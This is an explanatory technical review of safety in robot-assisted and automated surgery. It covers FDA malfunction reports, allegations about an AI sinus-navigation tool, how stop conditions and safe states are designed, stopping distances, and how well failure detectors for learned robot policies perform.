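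The team converted the operation in 62% of the reports of system errors, but this does not mean that 62% of fault stops end in conversion, because hospitals have little reason to report a fault that the surgeon clears within a minute without harm to the patient. In Tokyo, the team made no emergency conversions to open surgery in operations with a robot problem, but four system problems at one hospital are too few to establish a rate.

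MAUDE cannot supply reliable rates for other problems either, because many malfunctions seem to go unreported, even though the FDA requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries. Manufacturers and distributors sent about 98% of the reports, and the rest were voluntary. Studies by individual hospitals found malfunctions in an average of 3% of robotic operations, about six times the rate in the FDA data.

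The number of reports can also change without any change in the robots. Between 2006 and 2013, the number of reports per year grew about 32-fold, while the number of operations per year grew tenfold. In 2012, the da Vinci's manufacturer changed how it reported broken instruments, and in 2013, publicity about the safety of robotic surgery may have prompted more reports.

The database contains even less information about causes. Of the 86 deaths reported up to 2012, 27 had no stated cause. Device malfunctions appeared in 62% of the 410 injury reports from the same years. But a surgeon's mistake with a working robot is less likely to end up in a database of device problems, so malfunctions could account for a much smaller share of all injuries in robotic surgery.

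These figures are dated, because the data end in 2013 and the robots have since changed. But *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a review from July 2026, treats them as the most comprehensive available. Later analyses are narrower. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 546 events in FDA reports on robotic hip replacement from 2017 to 2021, and 55.7% of them were hardware failures during surgery. *Robotic stapler use* (Giffen, Ezzone and Ekwenna, 2021) attributed 31 complications since 2014 to robotic staplers, counting only those serious enough to need at least drug treatment. Both studies used MAUDE, so they have the same weaknesses.

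### How a fault leads to an injury

In one heart or lung operation that Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues examined, an electronic component failed and the robot raised a non-recoverable fault. The team had inadequate training and procedures for such faults. The surgeon decided to have the camera operated by hand rather than convert. The operation became very long, the patient lost the carbon dioxide that keeps the working space open, and an injury followed.

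The fault stop worked in this case. Alemzadeh and colleagues think the failed component and the training contributed to the injury, and that the surgeon's decision may have too. Requiring the team to convert after a set time spent troubleshooting might have prevented the injury.

In a coronary bypass operation reported in 2010, the surgeon moved her hand control and the instrument felt stuck, then jumped forward and punctured the patient's artery. No stop mechanism seems to have activated. The surgeon removed the damaged section and used the healthy part for the bypass. The manufacturer later replaced a component of the robot's arm.

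The da Vinci has an error code for a motor that does not respond as expected, so a self-check could in principle catch a stuck instrument. Perhaps the mismatch stayed within tolerance, or the jump came before the robot could react. A tighter tolerance might have prevented the injury, but it would also have stopped the robot more often for harmless friction.

### Recovering after a stop

After a fault stop, the team has to find out what went wrong while the patient lies under anaesthetic with instruments inside the body. A checklist may help. *Robotic Malfunction Checklist* (Desir, Gopal and colleagues, 2025) describes one for the da Vinci Xi, built from recordings of operations and the robot's service history. In a randomised trial, 31 trainee and senior surgeons had to resolve a series of simulated robot errors, some using the checklist and the others their usual methods.

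The group with the checklist resolved the third error 43% faster. They also reported a lower workload on most measures and more confidence about handling malfunctions in real operations. The result is promising but probably overstates the checklist's benefit somewhat, since the 43% is the most striking of several comparisons in a small trial. The checklist also covers the most common malfunctions, so it may help less with new kinds of fault. The trial did not measure whether patients did better.

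If the patient starts bleeding heavily or her heart stops, there may be no time to repair the robot. The team must then do an emergency undocking, removing the instruments, detaching the arms and moving the robot away to reach her. Büdeyri and colleagues describe one hospital's protocol, which only the surgeon at the console or the lead anaesthetist can start, by saying "Emergency undock". Everyone else has a fixed role. Practice with a real robot and a mannequin cut the time from three minutes to 40 seconds.

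At a community hospital in the same review, drills also made undocking faster, but the staff did not report feeling more knowledgeable or confident. Timing a team may therefore be a better way to judge its readiness than asking its members how ready they feel.

Staff seem to want to practise emergency undocking. In *A national cross-sectional analysis of stakeholder views*, Croghan, Fleming and colleagues (2025) surveyed 87 people in Ireland, most of them robotic surgeons, and 88.5% agreed that teams should rehearse it regularly. Only 20.7% thought that robotic surgery was riskier than other surgery in a sudden emergency.

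The 40 seconds begin when someone gives the order to undock. If an automated system has cut a vessel outside the camera's view, the bleeding could go unnoticed for much longer than the undocking takes. Drills can shorten that delay only if they also train people to spot the problem.

### Reports about AI-assisted sinus navigation

Fault stops offer little protection if a working device gives the surgeon wrong information. Patients and their lawyers allege that this happened with TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. The surgeon holds the instruments herself, and TruDi, which is not a robot, shows her where they are inside the patient's head.

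In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to its TruDi system. In roughly the three years before that, the FDA had received seven reports of TruDi malfunctions and one of an injury, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

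The FDA received these reports, and both stroke patients filed lawsuits in Texas, but no one has established that TruDi caused the injuries or that its AI played any part. The FDA does not intend its reports to determine causes, and Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits. Tangermann reports in *AI-Powered Surgery Tool Repeatedly Injuring Patients, Lawsuits Claim* that one suit alleges Acclarent set a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says that no credible evidence links TruDi or its AI to any injury.

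Reports per year rose about ninefold after the change, but the comparison doesn't include the number of operations in either period. If surgeons used TruDi much more often after 2021, that alone would account for some of the increase.

It is also unclear how the AI would have caused the alleged errors. Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. RBC's *Reuters описал опасности ИИ, помогающего хирургам при операциях*, a Russian account of the Reuters investigation, describes AI functions that outline anatomical structures and calculate the shortest permissible route to a target. Neither function tracks instruments, so an error in tracking or registration could have produced a wrong location without involving the AI. But if the AI drew an artery in the wrong place, a correctly tracked instrument could appear to be a safe distance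 from it. Tangermann describes the AI as confirming the position of the instruments, which would connect it more directly to the allegations.

Whatever caused the injuries, the alleged error resembles the misplaced tumour in the kidney experiments. A surgeon may notice that the picture on the screen does not match her view through the endoscope, but an automated system would need an independent measurement to detect the mismatch.

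### Working robots that do the wrong thing

Fault stops mostly check the robot for internal consistency, so they miss a cut to the wrong vessel if the robot moves exactly as commanded. Engineers can broaden these checks to account for the robot's physical motion and the surgical task. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) cites earlier work in which considering the motors' next positions and speeds detected unsafe events better than fixed limits on values such as torque commands. It also argues for different safety limits for different surgical gestures, since a movement that is normal while pulling a suture tight may be dangerous while cutting. But checks on the robot's movement still cannot detect that it is cutting the wrong tissue.

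In 2016, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues proposed further safeguards, including systems that monitor the surgeon, the patient and the device together, and barriers based on the patient's anatomy that keep instruments out of certain areas. Their recommendations suggest that the robots in the FDA reports generally lacked such protection, though manufacturers may have added some since.

The hospital data may also make fault stops seem to catch more than they do, because surgeons compensate for what the stops miss. In two of the Tokyo operations, the surgeon noticed soon after starting that an instrument was not moving smoothly. The team found no damage, and the problem disappeared after they restarted the robot, but nobody found the cause. With an automated system, no surgeon would have been moving the controls, so the robot would have had to detect the uneven movement itself, or a supervisor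 would have had to see it on a screen.

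## Setting stop conditions and choosing a safe state

The designers of an automated system have to decide before the operation which measurements should stop the procedure, at what values, and what the robot should do next. Each stop condition is a limit on a measured quantity that interrupts the procedure when crossed. The robot's response needs as much thought as the limit, because stopping in the wrong place can also injure the patient.

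### From a hazard to a condition

A hazard analysis starts from a possible harm and works back to a measurement. If engineers instead put a limit on every quantity the robot already measures, they would have many limits unrelated to any injury, and none for injuries that don't affect those measurements.

One such method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that older methods were meant to predict accidents caused by isolated component failures. STPA also covers unsafe interactions between components that all work correctly, which makes it suitable for the errors that fault stops miss.

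The analyst first names the accidents to prevent and the hazards, or system conditions, that could lead to them. She then draws the system as controllers that send commands and receive feedback, and works out when each command would be unsafe. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) distinguishes six cases: giving the command at all, failing to give it, giving it too early, giving it too late, applying it for too long, and stopping it too soon. The analyst turns each unsafe case into a constraint on the controller, such as "do not advance the drill after it has left the bone".

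Alemzadeh and colleagues used STPA on the RAVEN II research robot after reviewing almost 1,500 accident reports. They identified three hazards: unintended movement, collision or mechanical stress, and a robot that becomes unavailable or unresponsive during the procedure. Every stop causes the third, at least briefly. They therefore count it as unsafe both for the brakes to fail to engage after someone presses the stop button and for them to engage when no person or system has triggered a stop.

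STPA produces constraints in words. It does not supply the numerical threshold at which a robot should stop, and it covers only the situations the analyst thinks of.

### A drill that stops itself

A robot for chin surgery is an example of turning a constraint into a working stop. In *Preliminary clinical experience of robot-assisted surgery in treatment with genioplasty*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2021) used it to drill holes that guide the surgeon's later cut through the chin bone. The surgeon moves the arm into position, and the robot then drills and withdraws by itself. Lin and colleagues did not present their design as an STPA, but it can be described in the same steps.

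In automated bone drilling, the harm to prevent is damage to the nerves and blood vessels next to the bone. The unsafe action is a command that advances the drill for too long, so that the bit continues past the far side of the bone.

Next, the robot needs a measurable sign that this is about to happen. The surgeon works through a narrow incision inside the mouth and can hardly see the tip of the drill, and a depth calculated from the CT scan would include any registration error. Lin and colleagues therefore measured the force on the drill. The chin has a hard layer of bone on each side and softer bone in between, so the force rises, drops, rises again and drops again as the bit breaks through, forming an M shape on a graph.

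The robot stops when the force drops sharply for the second time and reaches a set threshold, because stopping at the first sharp drop would leave the hole half finished. As a backup, it also stops if it moves past a set position.

The designers then must decide how long the force must stay low before the drill stops. Drilling makes the sensor's readings jitter, so a single low reading is unreliable. A simple solution is to stop only after the reading has stayed below the limit for a set time. Lin and colleagues used a Kalman filter, which predicts the next reading from earlier ones and corrects the prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Both methods can delay the stop. If a drill advances at a hypothetical 1 mm per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds lets the bit travel 0.2 mm beyond the bone.

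The response is to stop and withdraw the bit. Withdrawing is fairly safe here because bone keeps its shape, so the bit can go back through the hole it has just made.

The average depth error was 0.32 mm, and the six patients whom Lin and colleagues followed for six months had no complications. But there was no comparison group, and a true complication rate of almost 40% could still produce none in six patients. The force rule could fail in a patient whose bone is so soft that the first drop is too faint to register. The robot would then count the breakthrough as the first drop and keep drilling until it reached the position limit. Engineers can't make that limit very tight, because the robot's drilling paths were off by an average of 1.4 mm in the one patient for whom Lin and colleagues report the figure.

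This robot partly contradicts the claim that automated surgery lacks self-initiated pauses, because it has operated on patients and stops based on what it measures in the bone. The second drop in force normally means the hole is finished, so stopping there is more like completing a task than raising an alarm. The position limit is closer to a self-initiated pause, since the drill can cross it while every component is working properly.

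### Conditions for other hazards

The table applies the same steps to eight hazards. Its only specific speed limit comes from Kilmer and colleagues' kidney system. Most of the other entries are suggestions, and engineers would have to find the exact values by testing the device.

| Hazard | Measurable sign | Limit | How long | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drill leaves the bone | Force on the drill | Second sharp drop, down to a threshold | Until the filtered signal shows it | Stop and withdraw |
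| Tool moves too fast | Speed of the tip | 2 mm/s in tissue | One control cycle | Slow down, and stop if the excess continues |
| Tool nears a protected structure | Distance from the tip to the modelled structure | Position error plus stopping distance | No wait | Cut energy and stop |
| Bone moves or tracking fails | Position and visibility of the markers | More movement than the plan tolerates, or no marker in view | A fraction of a second | Stop the cutter and register again |
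| Images are old | Time stamp, and movements since the last image | More than one planned pull and cut per image | No wait | Stop, and keep the grippers as they are |
| Tissue slips from a suction gripper | Suction pressure | Loss of the seal | A fraction of a second | Cut energy and stop both arms |
| Bleeding | Area of blood in view | Growth that suction does not clear | A few seconds | Stop cutting, keep the camera on and alert the surgeon |
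| No progress | Attempts at the same step | More than in successful runs | A count, not a time | Pause and ask |

An outdated camera image is dangerous because it looks normal. Suh, Han and colleagues (*Blackout vs. Freeze*, 2026) tested two learned policies for general-purpose robot arms, mostly in simulation, by replacing a camera's image with a black frame or a frozen one. When the wrist camera froze, the policies' commands stayed almost normal for the first 20 steps, or about one second. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds after the fault, the direction of the commands was almost unrelated to that of the normal commands.

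One of the policies completed 21% of its tasks with a black wrist image and none with a frozen one. Frozen images led to sustained contact forces above 100 newtons in 36% of runs. Black images never did, but they sometimes caused the policies to open the gripper and drop what they were holding. A surgical robot that loses its camera should therefore probably keep its grippers closed as well as stop its arms. These were not surgical robots, and ten trials per condition on a real arm only partly matched the simulation.

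Checking each image's age could catch a frozen camera within that first second. But the same limit would make the kidney system useless, because that system deliberately cuts along a path planned from an earlier image, and its average round of imaging, approval and cutting took about 75 seconds. A limit based on events makes more sense for the kidney system, such as allowing one planned pull and cut per image. The re-imaging version already worked that way, and the limit would have stopped the single-image version early in its deep cuts.

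Lack of progress is easier to measure. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* lists common errors for each gesture in suturing, and several are easy to count, such as reaching for the needle more than once or pushing it through the tissue in more than one movement. Setting a limit on attempts is harder. In each of the eight re-imaging resections, the supervisor sent back between zero and eight cutting plans. A limit of five would have stopped only the resection with eight, which went on to succeed. Since none of the eight resections failed, their data can't show what limit would separate a difficult resection from a failing one.

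Limits also need to change with the phase of the operation. *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2019) inserted artificial errors into correct movements, such as sudden jumps in position and a gripper that opened or closed at the wrong time. It found that typical failures depended on the segment of the task. The kidney system can switch limits easily because its program moves through 15 explicit states. A learned policy may have no such states, so the monitor has to infer the phase and could apply the wrong limit.

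Bleeding is probably the least developed stop condition in the table. Kilmer and colleagues leave handling it to future work. The growth of a pool of blood is a better sign of active bleeding than its area, because old blood can fill the view after the bleeding has stopped.

### Forbidden regions

Engineers can also define a region that the tool must not enter, such as the space around an artery. Such a forbidden region is one type of virtual fixture, which *SlicerROS2* (2025) defines as a constraint that a robot communicates to its operator through force and position signals. Another type guides the tool along a planned path. *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots* (2020) describes a method for generating forbidden regions directly from mesh models, which represent an organ's surface as a net of small flat faces. The software repeatedly calculates the distance from the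 tool to that surface.

There are two main ways to enforce the region. On a teleoperated robot, motors in the hand controls can push back against the surgeon as the tool approaches the boundary. *Virtual Fixture Assistance for Suturing in Robot-Aided Pediatric Endoscopic Surgery* (2019) notes that this works for the da Vinci but is generally not enough for arms with extra joints, because they can reach the same tip position in many postures, some of which might put another part of the arm inside the region. Those robots also need the second method, constraints inside the controller that block forbidden commands before they reach the motors. An automated system has no surgeon's hand to push against, so its designers have to use the second method.

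Some robots restrict the tool as well as the arm. *Evaluating the accuracy of a new robotically assisted system* describes a knee robot, tested on cadavers, that limits the power and range of its cutting tool to a safe zone. Russell Taylor of Johns Hopkins University argues that patient-specific models should keep robots within protective boundaries, in a commentary published alongside *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026).

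A boundary protects the patient only if the software's stored model still matches the patient's anatomy. The software calculates the distance between the tool's recorded position and the artery in the model. If the real artery has moved 5 mm since the last update, the tool can touch it while the calculated distance is still 5 mm. No alarm sounds because the tool has not crossed any limit.

With bone, surgical teams can largely prevent or measure this mismatch. In *Cement Removal from the Femur Using the ROBODOC System*, Yamamura, Nakamura and colleagues (2013) fixed each patient's leg to the robot and the operating table before milling. None of their 19 patients had a perforated or broken thigh bone, although the study had no control group. Many knee robots also rely on a rigid leg holder because, as *Real-time intraoperative motion-following robotic assistance improves efficiency and accuracy*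 explains, leg movement could otherwise shift the cutting guide away from the planned cut. Innolitics' *TSolution® One Total Knee Application*, a summary of the device's FDA clearance, mentions two markers for restoring registration after the bone has moved.

ROBODOC detects bone motion but still leaves some problems to the surgeon. *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty* says the surgeon has to press the emergency stop if something unexpected happens.

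A model of soft tissue has to change shape as the tissue does. *Real-to-Sim Registration of Deformable Soft Tissue with Position-Based Dynamics* (2020) tested such a model on a pork steak, with software that kept adjusting a simulation to match the camera image as the steak was pulled. These adjustments were important for representing the deformation correctly. But the software could only estimate the areas hidden behind the tool, and some of those estimates were inaccurate. The hidden areas are likely to include the tissue that the tool is about to touch.

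The kidney experiment shows how hard it would be to choose the size of a forbidden region. The planned cut ran 6 mm from the estimated tumour, so the region would have to be thinner than that. The real cuts came within 2.2 mm of the tumour on average, but a region 4 mm thick would have stopped them only if the arm had strayed from its planned path. If the arm followed the path but the estimate was wrong, the calculated distance would have stayed near 6 mm and the region would not have stopped the cut. In a separate test, the estimated cutting surface was off by about 2 mm on average, so errors in the estimate probably explain a good part of the thin margins.

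### Stopping distance

Kilmer and colleagues built three interlocks into the machinery of the kidney system, in addition to the supervisor's approval of each plan.

An assistant can operate two hardware cut-offs by hand. She can disable the software link through which the arms receive outside commands, using the robot's control pendant. The arms then reject new commands but still support their own weight, so the tools stay in place. She can also unplug the electrosurgical tool, which cuts off its energy immediately.

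The second kind of stop is a halt in the controller. The supervisor shuts down the program that sends movements to the arms, and a watchdog in the robot's driver software stops them within one control cycle, which is 0.002 seconds for the cutting arm and 0.008 seconds for the gripping arm. Because the halt operates below the program that plans the surgical steps, it doesn't have to wait for that program to reach a safe point.

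The third caps the tool's speed at 2 mm per second while cutting or inside tissue, 5 mm per second near tissue, and 60 mm per second in free space.

The cut-offs and the halt are emergency stops. The speed limits work automatically, but they slow the arm regardless of whether the operation is going well. The experiment's one emergency halt occurred when the cutting tool came too close to the suction pad. The collision software already tracks both objects, so engineers could easily have set a minimum distance between them as a stop condition.

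The stopping distance shows how much protection an interlock gives. It is the tool's speed multiplied by the total delay, which is the time needed to notice the problem, decide to stop and bring the arm to a halt. This calculation assumes the speed stays constant until the arm stops. The table compares the controller's delay alone, the delay if the problem first had to appear in a new image, and two possible delays for a supervisor.

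| Speed limit | Controller only, 0.002 s | New image and controller, 0.36 s | Supervisor, 1 s | Supervisor, 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm/s, in tissue | 0.004 mm | 0.7 mm | 2 mm | 6 mm |
| 5 mm/s, near tissue | 0.01 mm | 1.8 mm | 5 mm | 15 mm |
| 60 mm/s, free space | 0.12 mm | 21 mm | 60 mm | 180 mm |

Kilmer and colleagues calculate that the supervisor has about three seconds to respond during cutting, because the tool takes that long to cross a 6 mm margin at 2 mm per second. But the smallest margin in each re-imaging resection averaged 2.17 mm, and a tool that turned straight towards the tumour at that point would reach it in about 1.1 seconds. If the smallest margin were one standard deviation below that average, the tool would take only 0.6 seconds. These are worst cases, because the tool normally moves alongside the tumour, but an emergency stop has to be fast enough for them.

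At 60 mm per second, the tool would cross 6 mm in 0.1 seconds and 2.17 mm in 0.04 seconds, too fast for any supervisor to react. The free-space limit is therefore safe only well away from the patient. Before gripping the tumour, for example, the gripper moves to a point 20 mm above it. If it overshot that point at full speed, it would hit the tumour a third of a second later. The software also has to locate the tissue correctly to apply the lower limit at the right time, so a registration error could leave the wrong limit in force.

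The tip can move faster than 60 mm per second, because that limit applies only when the software plans a path for the tool. When it commands the joints directly, the limit in free space is 15 degrees per second. The tool sits on a 350 mm extension, so turning one joint at that rate could swing the tip at about 90 mm per second.

The controller's delay hardly matters at any of these speeds. Most of the stopping distance comes from the time it takes to notice the problem, which automatic detection could shorten. The kidney system needs about 0.35 seconds to take and interpret a new image, during which a cutting tool would move 0.7 mm. It can't do this during a cut, though, because its camera is mounted on the cutting arm and has to move into position first. Kilmer and colleagues suggest a second arm for the camera to save time, and this might also let the system check for problems during a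 cut.

### Where freezing is dangerous

The simplest response to a crossed limit is to freeze the robot. This works quite well for bone, because a half-milled cavity keeps its shape and the surgeon can finish it by hand. *Evidence for robots* describes a randomised trial of ROBODOC in which the system failed in 18% of the attempted robotic hip implantations, a high rate, but surgeons were able to complete those operations by hand.

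Soft tissue may keep moving after the robot stops. In a live-pig test of *Fiberbots*, thin robotic fibres for surgery, the team had to deal with abdominal organ movement caused by the ventilator before they could treat the target tissue. If a robot freezes with a needle halfway into the liver, the needle stays still while the liver slides up and down around it. *Autonomous Robotic Respiratory Motion Compensation and Needle Insertion via MRI Correspondence Models* describes a robot that estimates this movement from markers on the abdomen. It inserted needles into a liver phantom with an average error of 3.3 mm. Such a robot might pause the insertion but keep following the patient's breathing, which would be safer than locking its joints.

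Freezing the arm also does not cut power to the tool. The kidney system's electrosurgical unit is not programmable, so halting the controller would leave a live needle in the tissue until someone switched off the current. The supervisor controls the halt and an assistant controls the plug, so they have to act together. Motorised tools have a similar problem. Yamamura and colleagues mention a risk of heat injury when ROBODOC mills bone cement without enough cooling, so a stop should not shut off the cooling water while the cutter is still turning.

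The table compares five responses in five situations. Its entries are based on how each injury would happen, not on trials comparing the responses, and surgeons would have to adapt them to the device and the patient.

| Situation | Hold | Retract | Release | Cut energy | Finish to the next safe point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live electrosurgical tip in tissue | Keeps heating the same spot | Safer once the current is off | Loose tissue may fall against the tip | Do this first | Only if the tip's position is certain |
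| Needle halfway through tissue | May tear tissue that moves | Must follow the path of entry | Lets a straight needle move with the tissue, but a suture needle may get lost | No effect on an unpowered needle | Often best for a suture needle |
| Clamped kidney artery | Keeps the kidney without blood | Tools can leave, but the clamp stays on | Restores blood flow, but the cut may bleed | Stops the cutting, not the loss of blood supply | Often best if the tumour's position is certain |
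| Guidewire in a vessel | Reasonable for a short time | Moves the tip away from danger, but may lose access | The wire may drift | No effect on an unpowered wire | Risky if it means pushing further |
| Active bleeding | Good only if the tool is pressing on the vessel | Clears the view, but may remove that pressure | May open a vessel that the gripper was holding shut | Stops further cutting, but the surgeon may need the current to seal the vessel | Only if the next step closes the vessel |

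The safe response is clearest for an electrosurgical tip. The system should switch off the current and stop the arm at the same time, because if it switched off only the current, the arm would push the unpowered tip through the tissue. Once the arm has stopped, the system can hold the tip in place or withdraw it, depending on what surrounds it.

The best response for a needle depends on its shape. A robot can pull a straight needle back out the way it went in, but pulling a curved suture needle straight back could tear the tissue. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* lists failing to remove a suture needle along its curve as an error. If the tip is about to emerge, completing the stitch may do less damage than reversing. The same reasoning applied in Tokyo, where a jammed stapler left an artery half cut.

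A clamped artery limits how long any pause can safely last. The phantoms had no blood supply, but their timings give some idea of how much delay rejected plans add. On copies of the same kidney, a resection with one rejected plan took just under 10 minutes, and a resection with eight took almost 18, or about 66 seconds for each additional rejection. Suction also failed three times on copies of that kidney, which may explain part of the difference. A surgeon might accept one such delay to avoid cutting into the tumour, but several false alarms in one operation could harm the kidney.

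When something goes wrong with a guidewire, the most dangerous response is usually to keep pushing, since the tip could go through the vessel wall. Retracting the wire automatically can make the surgeon lose her route to the target, and may do damage if the wire has caught on something. Holding it still gives her time to find out what the problem is.

Bleeding can make an otherwise sensible response harmful. If a gripper is squeezing the injured vessel, opening it makes the bleeding worse. If the gripper is elsewhere, holding it still does nothing to control the bleeding and may block the surgeon's access. To choose correctly, the robot would need to identify the source of the bleeding, which it may not be able to see. Until someone shows that a robot can do this reliably, the safest automatic response is probably to stop cutting, leave the grippers as they are and call the surgeon immediately.

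Designers therefore have to choose a safe state for each phase of an operation. They could start from the kidney system's normal shutdown, which withdraws the cutting arm before releasing the suction and moving the gripper away. If the suction were released first, the partly detached tumour could drop back against the cutting tool. They would also have to check whether the suction stays on after an emergency halt, because the gripper also receives its commands through software.

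The patient may have to wait in that state longer than planned. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026), which covers robots in general, says that a robot should remain in a safe state and alert the operator if a transfer of control to her fails. No state is fully safe while the kidney's artery is clamped. The pause therefore needs its own time limit, agreed with the surgeon before the operation. The team should also decide beforehand whether, at that limit, it will finish the resection by hand or remove the clamp and control the bleeding.

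## Setting confidence thresholds for failure detectors

The stop conditions described so far depend on quantities an engineer can name, such as the force on a drill. Many failures have no such quantity. For example, a needle can sit crooked in the gripper while every force and distance stays within its limit. For these failures, engineers use a failure detector, software that scores how abnormal an execution looks. If the score exceeds a set value, called the confidence threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the system must pause or ask for help.

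Engineers can judge a threshold by its detection rate, the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm, and its false alarm rate, the share of successful runs that trigger one. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates, so engineers can usually catch more failures by accepting more needless interruptions.

### Signals of a failure

The policy's own confidence is the signal that takes the least extra computation to obtain, because the policy already produces it. OpenVLA, for example, is a vision-language-action model, a general-purpose policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It assigns a probability to each possible movement, and *CalVLA* (2026) calls a summary of these probabilities "native confidence".

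Engineers can also train an ensemble of models on the same data, each from a different random starting point, and use the disagreement among their outputs as a signal. The outputs tend to agree in familiar situations and may diverge in unfamiliar ones. Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, used this disagreement to decide when a robot should hand over to a person.

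A single policy can also be inconsistent over time. If it plans several movements at once, successive plans overlap, and a detector can check whether they agree. A sudden change of plan may be a sign of trouble, but this check would miss a policy that keeps repeating the same useless movement, because its plans agree.

Other detectors monitor the scene. Some are trained on images from successful runs and flag unusual ones. Others use a world model, which uses recent images and the robot's commands to predict what the camera will show next. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a world model for two-armed robots that handle cables in data centres. Their two scores were the model's uncertainty about its prediction and the difference between the prediction and what happened.

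A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, can assess from the video whether the task is going well. It may detect a lack of progress even when each moment looks normal, but someone has to describe the task and its likely failures in words.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of most of these signals on the same 320 failed and 80 successful runs. The paper's own detector, FoMo-FD, also uses a world model. For signals that need images, the table gives the results for the robot's wrist camera.

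| Signal | Score used in the test | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own confidence | Spread of the movements that the policy samples | 29.4% | 0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | Change in disagreement among three policies | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| Unusual observations | How improbable the image and the robot's state are | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| World model, uncertainty | Spread of 16 sampled predictions | 4.1% | 0% |
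| World model, prediction error | Distance from a single prediction | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| World model, FoMo-FD | Misfit between the actual outcome and the range of normal ones | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Vision-language model | Yes-or-no judgement | 17.8% | 16.2% |

The ranking is less general than it looks because the designers of the winning detector adapted the other methods themselves. The vision-language model was also fairly small, with 8 billion parameters, received only one frame per second, and had not been trained for the tasks. A stronger model might do much better.

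The 4.1% for world-model uncertainty is especially hard to generalise from, because the method's success apparently depends on the task and the implementation. In Ward and colleagues' own experiments, both of their scores outperformed five other methods. Their model outputs its uncertainty directly, while Huang and colleagues estimated it from the spread of a different model's predictions.

### Why a policy can be confident and wrong

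After a missed grasp, a policy may still make the movements for lifting and passing the needle, with no drop in confidence. *CalVLA* attributes this to imitation training, which teaches a policy which movement an expert would make in a given situation but does not explicitly teach it whether the task will succeed. In the demonstrations, lifting the needle nearly always follows closing the gripper. If an empty gripper looks much like one holding a thin needle, the policy will likely assign lifting a high probability.

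Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that these policies were miscalibrated, meaning that their confidence did not match how often they succeeded. A well-calibrated policy succeeds in about 90% of the runs to which it assigns 90% confidence. They proposed two corrections that require little computation. One combines the policy's outputs for several wordings of the same instruction, and the other rescales the confidence of each part of the movement. But rescaling a single score cannot separate a failing run from a successful one with the same score. *CalVLA* instead trains the policy further on the outcomes of its own attempts, so that its probabilities also reflect whether those attempts succeeded.

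An ensemble only partly solves the problem, because its members learn from the same demonstrations and can make the same mistake. Huang and colleagues made the needle or ring slip in the gripper in 40 simulated runs. Neither the ensemble nor the spread of sampled movements raised a timely alarm in any of them, while FoMo-FD did in all 40. The policy's output is still useful for detecting some failures, since the spread of sampled movements revealed all 20 insecure needle grasps, two more than FoMo-FD did.

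### How FoMo-FD scores a run

FoMo-FD checks whether the robot's commands have had their normal effect on the scene. It learns that effect only from successful demonstrations, because recorded failures are scarce and nobody can list every failure in advance. One operator recorded 250 demonstrations for each of two simulated tasks and 100 for each of two tasks on a real robot. The policies learned from the same demonstrations.

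The first step compresses each camera image into 2,048 numbers that describe its content. This makes the prediction easier and reduces the influence of irrelevant pixel details.

Next, the world model receives four successive compressed images and the four movements the policy commands after them. From these, it learns the range of images that could normally appear after those movements. The real robot runs at about ten steps per second, so the prediction covers 0.4 seconds.

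The score then measures how badly the actual image fits that range. FoMo-FD uses flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise gradually into realistic data. The network can also run in reverse and compute which noise would have produced the image that the camera recorded. This noise should look ordinary if the image follows normally from the earlier images and the commands, but it tends to lie unusually far from the centre of the noise distribution if the image does not. The score is the squared distance from that centre.

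The other two scores from the same world model did much worse than FoMo-FD for different reasons. One measures the distance from a single predicted fold, but tissue can fold in several harmless ways, so the score treats the others as errors. The uncertainty score measures only how sure the model was beforehand and does not take into account what happened.

The robot's commands matter most when the images look normal. The researchers froze the camera in ten runs on the real robot, and FoMo-FD detected the freeze in nine of them in the wrist view. A version that ignored the commands detected it in two. A still image is only unusual if the robot has been commanded to move.

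### What FoMo-FD caught and missed

Huang and colleagues tested the detector in simulation and on the da Vinci Research Kit, a laboratory version of the da Vinci, with synthetic tissue. They used 20 failure modes in four groups: poor grasps, wrong positions, disturbances in the scene, and faults in sensing or movement. They caused 230 of the 320 failures deliberately, and the policies produced the other 90. A second, fixed camera recorded the same runs.

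| Task | Detected, wrist view | Detected, fixed view | False alarms, wrist view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a needle (simulated) | 118 of 120 | 52 of 120 | 0 of 20 |
| Placing a ring over a post (simulated) | 112 of 120 | 33 of 120 | 2 of 20 |
| Pulling tissue aside (real robot) | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| Inserting a shunt, a small tube (real robot) | 37 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
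| All tasks | 306 of 320 (95.6%) | 148 of 320 (46.2%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) |

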